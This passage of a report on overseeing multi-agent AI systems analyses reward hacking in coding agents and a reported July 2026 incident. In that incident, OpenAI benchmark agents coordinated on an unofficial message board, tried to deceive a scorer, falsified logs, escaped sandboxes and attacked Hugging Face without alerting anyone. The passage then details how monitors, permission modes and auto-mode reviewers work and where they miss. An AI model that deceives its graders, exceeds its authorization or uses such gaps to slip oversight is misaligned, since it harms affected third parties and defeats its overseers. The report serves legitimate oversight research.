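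Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, looked for copying in a more ordinary setting, with one agent, one small code repository and one failing test. Without changing the tests, the agent could pass only by writing the expected answer for a particular input into the code. In some runs, the code already contained such a trick, with a note that it had been approved. Claude Code didn't copy the trick in any of its 200 runs, but it also didn't remove it in any of the 80 runs where it was present.

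Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts rather than from old code. That could be right, but the test used only two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments didn't cheat even when it could see an accepted cheat. The different results may therefore come from the models rather than the setting. Running Mawer's test on GPT-5.6 Luna would help settle this.

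### Separate agents on a shared message board

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a much larger group that nobody had planned and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers had launched these agents separately and intended to keep them isolated, so none was a subagent of another. Each had its own sandbox and a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To complete its task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof.

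OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and reported that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

All the sandboxes got their software packages from one shared service, and the agents discovered they could leave messages there. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

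Less than an hour after the board began, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. Submitting those flags would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. METR believes OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

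### An orchestrator that created none of its workers

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], found the board. It had the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes. PHASEONE[big] began dividing up the work of fooling the scorer. Some agents looked for ways to alter the software they were supposed to break into, while others worked on their own records or on the scoring itself.

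PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. It acted as an orchestrator for agents it hadn't created, and it had no authority over them beyond their willingness to cooperate.

The agents developed rules for managing shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents started signing important messages cryptographically. The rules worked better in some cases than in others. When one agent's file went missing and that agent didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown before replacing the file, and the agent later thanked the teammate. Another agent proposed a risky step, allowed about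 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived.

Some experiments would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent argued that the volunteer should keep its word because its task was already lost and the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

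Such volunteers let the group learn things that no agent could learn alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not observe its own scoring, but a few volunteers arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the board as giving the agents a "capability uplift", since they could also use methods that others had discovered. The same thing happened on a small scale among Anthropic's 45 agents, which built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw.

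### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent came across valid login credentials for Hugging Face that had leaked online, and it shared them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents left their other projects to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined quickly, and about 700 agents took part in all.

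PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack, but other agents led it. One of the main coordinators was the first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. By then interest in the attack had dropped, partly because it had revealed little about the scorer.

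METR used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| :-- | :-- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
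| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the low figure for assignments suggests that most agents joined because they had read about a promising discovery, not because another agent had told them to. Shutting down PHASEONE[big] might therefore have done little to stop the attack.

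Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the permission effect in Vaid's experiments, though it is only one agent's remark. Another agent decided not to take part. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

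Agents could restrain one another but rarely did. None alerted a person, and when METR searched about 1,300 records, it found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some had decided that reporting the problem wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report it and didn't look for one.

### What OpenAI found about the causes

OpenAI traced much of the behavior to tasks that its models couldn't solve. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

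(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved.

That doesn't necessarily mean failure itself made agents look for help. An agent stops when it solves its task, while one that hasn't solved it keeps running and has more time to come across the board. OpenAI also found that participation rose with reasoning effort, the setting that determines how many tokens a model can use for thinking. An agent with more tokens also has more chances to find the board, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model more willing to cooperate in cheating. Whichever explanation is right, a hard task combined with a high token limit made participation more likely.

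OpenAI's third explanation is that it trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalized from this to unofficial channels. During training, some agents left notes in shared systems as memory or to test something. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began exchanging information, even when the official tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

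This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the research model learned to use message boards through direct practice. The model was in training while an earlier board was running on the same package service, so it may have practiced there. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the official tool to find out how much the tool contributed, and it reports no such comparison.

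### An outlier, a warning or a negligent experiment

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents away from their goals. This description has some merit, since the agents were also running without the safeguards of OpenAI's products, and those safeguards greatly reduced such behavior in later tests.

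But the combination had occurred before. In May, during training, agents set up a message board on the same service, and by 26 May they were using what they learned there to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took over the service and also shared information on a board there. OpenAI missed several warnings before moving to a clean copy of the service on 6 July, and agents had a new board running two days later. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that the July group had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. These repeated incidents are hard to call outliers within OpenAI's systems, although such incidents may still be rare elsewhere.

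Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes a much darker view, which is not METR's. Cotra had expected to find a few agents stealing answers but found hundreds working on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra judges the incident to be more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or looked up answers, to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents would first establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, then interfere with its monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

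The agents' behavior supports Cotra's point about scale and cooperation better than it supports the rest of the scenario. Their goal was to pass a test. They tried hard to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found that they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, but it found only weak and rare signs that they wanted to deceive people. Cotra replies that they could easily have deceived people if they had been worried about human investigators, and that a later group might be. Nothing in the incident rules this out. But nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are, so we can't tell whether "halfway" is accurate.

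In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) rejects this kind of language altogether. Newport describes an agent as a fairly simple program that calls a language model in a loop, and argues that a company that runs such a loop without supervision and connects it to powerful tools should expect unpredictable behavior and be liable for the damage. Newport also objects to treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, because models sometimes invent plausible reasons and may repeat themes from the science fiction in their training data.

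Newport at first explained the "swarm" as ordinary subagents. After readers pointed out the mistake, Newport looked more closely at METR's report and added a correction. The correction matters because an orchestrator is designed to start subagents, while these agents had found a way around their design.

The doubt about written reasoning is a good reason to treat the table of motives with caution. It matters less for the account of what happened, which rests mainly on messages and actions. For example, the agents had a method for producing every flag, yet they spent days on work that makes sense only if they expected a further check. Both their reasoning and their messages to one another mention such a check. Saying that they held this false belief about the scorer explains their behavior well, whether or not they are anything like people.

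Newport's argument about responsibility is also compatible with Cotra's fears. Even if OpenAI is at fault for running the experiment without enough supervision, the result can still be a warning about what such agents can do.

### What METR could not investigate

The disagreement between OpenAI and Cotra depends partly on whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how training produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover any of these questions. It was also limited to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the boards in May and the activity on 19 July.

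OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

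The investigators had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack. They could read records of what it had done, but they couldn't run it again with a solvable task, a smaller budget or clearer instructions to see whether it behaved differently, so outsiders have largely been unable to test OpenAI's account of the causes. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although agents running on that model had joined the attack.

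The evidence for the basic facts is much stronger. METR's records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July, and METR could identify the agent responsible for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. Missing records are therefore unlikely to change the broad picture of how many agents took part or how they organized themselves.

### The difference from an ordinary agent tree

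In an ordinary agent tree, all the agents work toward one user's goal. The agents on the message board had hundreds of different tasks and were not allowed to communicate. Many of their tasks were impossible, and their budgets could be far larger than those in OpenAI's products. We can therefore learn little from the incident about how often subagents in Claude Code or Codex would cooperate against a user's wishes.

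It does show that limits on a tree can miss some of the agents involved. A cap on depth or on the number of subagents applies to agents that the orchestrator creates. PHASEONE[big] directed agents that were already running, so a cap wouldn't have applied to them. Suppose three developers at a company each start a migration, and all three trees use the same code repository. Any agent that can leave a file in the repository can send a message to agents in the other trees, even though the trees are formally separate. If the developers have given them incompatible goals, the result could resemble Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages.

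A false belief can also spread more easily through a tree than it did on the board, because subagents usually can't read and question the original messages as any agent on the board could. If an orchestrator tells eight subagents that the supplier's dates are in local time when they aren't, each may convert its five places wrongly, and the eight matching reports will look like confirmation.

Cheating could spread through the files. If one subagent writes code only to pass a date test, and the code also passes the full suite, the next subagent to open that file will find a cheat that works and appears to have been approved. Vaid's results suggest that some models would very likely copy it. Mawer's results suggest that recent Claude models might not copy it, but would leave it there for the next agent to find. Someone who catches the cheat should therefore delete it as well as reject it, though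 Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deletion is enough to stop the copying.

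## Monitoring many agents over long runs

Cheating is hard to find when many agents work for days. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and strategies that nobody approved. Strategies are the hardest to detect because they may not be apparent from any single action.

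### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Suppose the user in the migration has also asked for the finished module to be published. One subagent copies some real customer orders into a test file to give the date tests realistic dates. Another adds the test folder to the files for publication because the supplier's guide recommends including examples. The orchestrator then publishes everything, including the customer orders. Each action could pass a reasonable check. Reading one agent's whole trajectory wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the copying, packaging and publishing are in three different trajectories.

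OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about single agents after its long-running model got around an automated check. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so a monitor has to consider what the agent is working toward across the whole sequence.

Accidents can also look acceptable step by step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and three-quarters were irreversible. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Deleting a folder is often harmless, and the command alone doesn't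 show whether anyone needed the contents.

### What the record must contain

To detect the leak of customer orders, a monitor needs to know that the three agents belong to one tree, and that the file one subagent wrote is the file another prepared for publication. A plain log lists actions in chronological order but doesn't show how information passed between agents, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method first reconstructs this flow by connecting each step that produced information with the later steps that used it. It then works backwards from the visible failure to the steps that could have caused it.

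The record also needs the instructions each agent received. Without them, nobody could trace the broken public interface to the sentence that the orchestrator left out. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI analyst the records of 220 failed runs and asked it to name the component responsible and the decisive step. With only the agents' outputs, it named the right component in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Letting the analyst rerun parts of the work raised the figure for steps only to 33%.

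Some of the difficulty lies in deciding what "the right step" means. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. For the broken interface, that is the orchestrator's incomplete task message. But Chen, Wang and colleagues shift responsibility to a later agent if its job was to catch the error. By their definition, a subagent that was told to check the interface and approved the change would be at fault. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that locating failures is a heavy burden for human annotators, who often disagree.

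The record also has to include shared storage. A monitor that followed only official messages between agents would have missed all 70,000 messages and files on the board at OpenAI. To reconstruct events there, METR had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. It also found that some agents had exchanged files through outside services, and a copy of the board would not include those files.

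Finally, the agents must not be able to alter the record. In one of the records that agents falsified in July, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. OpenAI's statement and METR's findings could both be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

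One way to protect a record is to make it outside the agents' environment. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a separate program to copy everything passing between the scaffold and the model. This would preserve every instruction and reply, but if a tool result were falsified before it reached the model, the copy would contain only the false version. To detect this, a monitor would also need a log from the machine that ran the command.

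### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the agent's whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the agent's actions and let it continue if it was a false alarm.

When OpenAI replayed what it describes as a small set of situations involving earlier misbehavior, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of it. OpenAI doesn't say how many unwanted actions it tested, how many the safeguards caught or how often they interrupted harmless work. The replays were also inexact, because the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms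 were evidently a problem.

OpenAI gives three examples of the low-severity actions that the safeguards missed:

- The model started another Codex session with a setting that turns off the usual protections, although it could have done the job without that setting.
- When a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines belonging to its user. It also tried, without success, to enter machines belonging to other employees.
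- When its commands kept hanging, the model issued one that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. That command timed out too.

The third action did no damage, but only because it failed. The first action would matter more in an agent tree, where a parent that can start a child with fewer protections could give that child work that the parent's protections would block.

Fixed rules can monitor an agent's trajectory without an AI judge. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns a programming agent's run into a graph of its actions. Before the agent carries out an action it has chosen, the system adds the action to the graph and applies fixed rules to detect drift. It asks a model for advice only when the rules detect a problem. According to the paper, an AI judge can make errors and then base its advice on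 them. Fixed rules give the same result for the same actions, but they can detect only patterns that someone has described in advance.

### Warnings before the attack

Detecting a problem also isn't enough if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and OpenAI's own technical report describe several missed chances to respond in 2026:

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
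| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to communicate through the package service in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
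| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its own agents to the breach |

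Detection worked in June, with an alert coming a day after agents had taken over the package service. The responders correctly identified the test and the message board but misjudged how serious the incident was. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of the board. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

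OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing allows for this, since the new board's first message came about 60 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed private data. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI gives no test results to support the claim, and it expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Before the incident, it monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and not in research tests like ExploitGym.

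Checks on individual actions might also have helped. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the model it uses to review risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

OpenAI's new rule for responding to alarms addresses the mistake in June more directly. The responsible teams are expected to pause the activity after receiving a severe alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The responders in June knew the alarm was genuine, so this rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe.

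Agents in an AISI hacking test took sustained action against real people. In response, the institute paused its highest-risk tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much work it can take to understand such an event afterwards. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read each one and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

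The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with large nested trees of subagents. This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

The analysis also contained errors and poor judgments that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They tried to check it by hand, but passages from the transcripts were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make deception look more innocent or the agents' cooperation more impressive. Since Sol agents had also joined the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that some of the analysts had lied to them, although they noticed no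 case of it.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it also says the investigation could not have been done in the available time without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat, and the most important facts could be checked against the messages themselves.

Incomplete records also hampered the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a larger set, chosen because the agents had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their report each time they returned. The transcripts also didn't give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times before they could work out who had influenced whom.

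### How well models find the first mistake

Even in much shorter runs, models have trouble identifying where an agent went wrong. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in failed runs from three kinds of work, then asked six models to find it. The software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps. These are the results for three of the models:

| Judge | Found the first mistake, software | Found the first mistake, computer use | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
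| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's other figures. No judge found the exact mistake in more than 26.8% of software runs or 32.3% of computer-use runs. The judges often came close, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs. They did better on scientific data analysis, where runs averaged only ten steps and the best judge found the exact mistake 63% of the time.

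The final step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, so the end of a run often shows no sign of what went wrong. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. In software work, an agent's next step was wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3% after a correct one. A judge may therefore have to find the original mistake among many later ones. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

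False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most runs are presumably fine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 software runs go wrong. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would flag about 8 of the 10, along with about 540 of the 990 good runs. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about 170 false alarms but catch only 3 of the 10. AISI faced the same trade-off when it built a monitor to find cheating in its tests. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may still miss cases.

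After Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on labeled mistakes, it located failures better than the much larger judges. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at the same task, the success rate on one set of computer tasks was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of software tasks, the rate rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. These gains came from choosing among finished attempts, which is a different job from interrupting a bad attempt before it does harm.

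Today's best models are newer than the six judges and may do better. But the judges' accuracy fell as runs got longer, and the OpenAI transcripts were far longer than these. Progress on finding failures in teams of agents has also been gradual. The method from Liao and colleagues improved on the previous best by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Monitors currently get much of their information from the reasoning that agents write before they act, but this reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text tend to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can improve models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to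 monitor, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

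In August, OpenAI responded to the July incident with a plan to extend the monitoring of written reasoning to every workload in which a model can use tools. These findings make that plan look less reliable than it did then. It still makes sense for current models, which often state their intentions plainly, but monitors for later models will probably need to rely more on independent records of what agents did.

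### Whether people can oversee a swarm

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, thinks large groups of them should be illegal. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that agents need human supervision and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing groups of agents. The DeepMind researchers hope agents will monitor one another but admit that how to do this is an unsolved problem.

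METR's trouble with its AI analysts supports Davenport's doubts about AI monitors. However, the analysts used a model that had taken part in the attack, and a model that hadn't would have been easier to trust.

Davenport's limit has less support. He offers no measurement for the figure of ten, and even a single agent can produce more text than a person can read. Reviewing a million tokens from each of nine agents would take 450 hours. However, Lean checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that 1,000 agents produced, so nobody had to read their work to know the proof was correct. Lean couldn't show what else the agents had done, so a large team would still need some other check on its behavior.

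AI-assisted review is the only practical way to read everything that large teams of agents produce, but people can still examine samples, investigate alarms and decide how to respond. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue shows that oversight depends on human judgment as well as the monitor's.

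## Limiting and stopping the agents

Ordinary software enforces some limits, so they work even if nobody notices an alarm. Before a run, the user can set permissions and caps and run the agents in a sandbox. During the run, a person or a second model can block individual actions, and at the end someone has to make sure everything has stopped. Any of these controls can apply to the orchestrator but not to the agents below it.

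### What a subagent may do

In Claude Code, the permission mode determines which actions need approval. Manual mode requires the user's approval for most edits and commands, while accept-edits mode allows file edits without it. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user, and bypass mode skips almost all checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, starting a subagent needs no approval even in Manual mode, so users may be asked to approve commands from subagents they never agreed to start.

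A subagent normally gets its parent's mode. Users can write a different one into the subagent's definition, but Anthropic explains that the main conversation's mode decides whether this has any effect:

| Mode of the main conversation | What happens to the subagent's own setting |
| :-- | :-- |
| Auto, accept-edits or bypass | Claude Code ignores it |
| Plan (proposes changes without making them) | Claude Code ignores it, except for some team members |
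| Manual | It applies, but it can't be bypass |

In Manual mode, a subagent can therefore have more freedom than its parent, for instance to edit files without asking. In auto mode, the user can't make one subagent ask for approval while the others carry on, but can take away some of its tools. A reviewing subagent with only reading and search tools can't change files, but it also can't run the migration's 200 tests. To block a single command instead of a whole tool, the user needs a deny rule, which applies to the main conversation and its subagents in every mode.

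In Codex, subagents inherit the sandbox, and the user can make a particular subagent read-only. But OpenAI notes that the user's choices during a session override a subagent's own configuration. If the user turns off protections halfway through the migration, every subagent that starts afterwards runs without them, even one configured as read-only.

Hermes gives each subagent its parent's tools, except those for questioning the user, sending messages, writing to shared memory and scheduling jobs. The model can't choose a subagent's tools, so an agent can't grant a subagent something it lacks itself. Credentials can be harder to separate than tools. In OpenClaw, a sandboxed agent can't start an unsandboxed subagent, but the main agent's logins are always available to its subagents as a fallback.

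Agents inherit limits only when the scaffold creates them. When OpenAI's long-running model started another Codex session with the usual protections off, that session was a separate program rather than a subagent. Claude Code's auto mode blocks such launches by default.

A sandbox is also only as secure as the services it can reach. In July, the agents escaped their sandbox through the shared package service. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and recommends several independent controls for each purpose. Tighter isolation requires the user to configure access to every new thing the agents need. For example, a migration that has to download the supplier's new package will stall until someone allows the download.

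### One budget for the orchestrator or one for the tree

A token budget that counts every agent can limit total use, unlike caps on depth or on the number of agents running at once. Suppose the user allows the migration 500,000 tokens. The orchestrator needs 50,000, and each of eight subagents needs 150,000 to convert and test its five places, for a total of 1.25 million.

| | Budget counts only the orchestrator | Shared budget, eight subagents at once | Shared budget, three at a time |
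| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Tokens used | 1,250,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Subagents that finish | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Places converted and tested | 40 | Possibly none | 15 |

In the first case, the run uses two and a half times as many tokens as the user allowed, while the orchestrator's meter shows 10% of the budget used. A shared budget limits the total, but if all eight subagents start together, each has only 56,250 tokens, little more than a third of what it needs, and they could all run out halfway through. Running fewer at a time takes longer, but some pieces will be finished if the budget runs out.

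OpenAI describes a Codex goal's budget as belonging to one thread, and each subagent has its own thread. If the accounting follows that description, a goal's budget works like the first column. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a separate setting that caps the total tokens used by all the subagents. When they reach the cap, the parent has to combine whatever work is complete. Vaughan calls this "a natural forcing function for incremental progress", which is true only if some of the work is complete by then. Vaughan's sample configuration allows 50,000 tokens and six threads, or about 8,300 tokens per thread if they share equally.

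A clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" in a Claude Code goal has the same gap, because it counts turns in the main conversation. Eight subagents could work for an hour between two of those turns. Users can set a separate turn limit for each subagent, but reaching it doesn't necessarily end the work. Claude Code marks the subagent's output as partial, and the orchestrator can decide whether to resume the same subagent.

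Time limits can stop useful work too. Hermes used to end any subagent after 300 seconds, and later 600, until Nous Research found that this kept killing agents that were busy with long reviews or research. By default, Hermes now interrupts a subagent only when it shows no activity for 450 seconds, or 1,200 seconds if it is waiting for a tool. A subagent that keeps rerunning the same three failing tests counts as active, so only its limit of 250 tool-calling turns will stop it.

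Some caps probably have very little downside. Hermes allows two subagents in total by default when a user runs it with a single command and no later conversation. Nous Research found that most subagents in benchmark runs of this kind only checked the parent's work, and each had to reread the project first.

### Automatic review of actions

Setting a goal in Claude Code doesn't change the permission mode, so an unattended run also needs auto mode. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, but Anthropic lists Manual as the starting mode for non-interactive runs. Nobody is there to approve anything during those runs, so the user has to select auto mode.

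Auto mode handles each action in a fixed order:

```
if one of the user's rules covers the action:
    follow the rule
otherwise, if it reads a file or edits one inside the project:
    allow it, with a few exceptions
otherwise:
    ask the reviewing model to allow or block it
```

The reviewing model reads the user's messages, the project's instruction files and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't see tool results either, since a file or web page could contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick check that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. A blocked agent is supposed to look for a safer route rather than try to get around the block.

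In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions from a sample of 10,000. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

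Auto mode does little to enforce some of the migration's rules, because ordinary edits to project files skip the reviewer. The reviewer would treat "leave this file alone" as a reason to block an action, but it doesn't check an ordinary edit to that file, or one that changes a public function. Compaction can also delete the user's instruction, and the reviewer then has no record of it. A deny rule for the protected file avoids both problems, but it also stops the run at 199 tests if the last one requires editing that file, even if the user would have allowed the edit.

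Subagents create a further problem for the reviewer. In a subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's task message takes the place of the user's request, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks authorized. If the orchestrator decided by itself to publish the finished module and delegated the job, a reviewer that saw only the subagent's conversation would find an order to publish. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions, and finally the subagent's whole history before the result goes back. This last review happens after the subagent has acted, and if it finds something wrong, auto mode still delivers the result but attaches a warning for the orchestrator.

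### When nobody can approve

If a Codex user is present, subagents' approval requests appear with a label showing which thread they came from. If nobody can answer, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. In Claude Code and Hermes, subagents have no tool for asking the user questions, so a subagent that is unsure has to guess or report the problem to its orchestrator.

Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 blocks on average. If the count includes subagents, a large migration could reach the 20-block limit overnight and then pause until the user responds.

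Non-interactive runs have no user to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached either threshold. Under the current rule, the action is still blocked but the agent keeps working. A series of false alarms therefore no longer ends an overnight run, but an agent can also keep trying forbidden actions, and the reviewer may eventually miss one.

### How well review works

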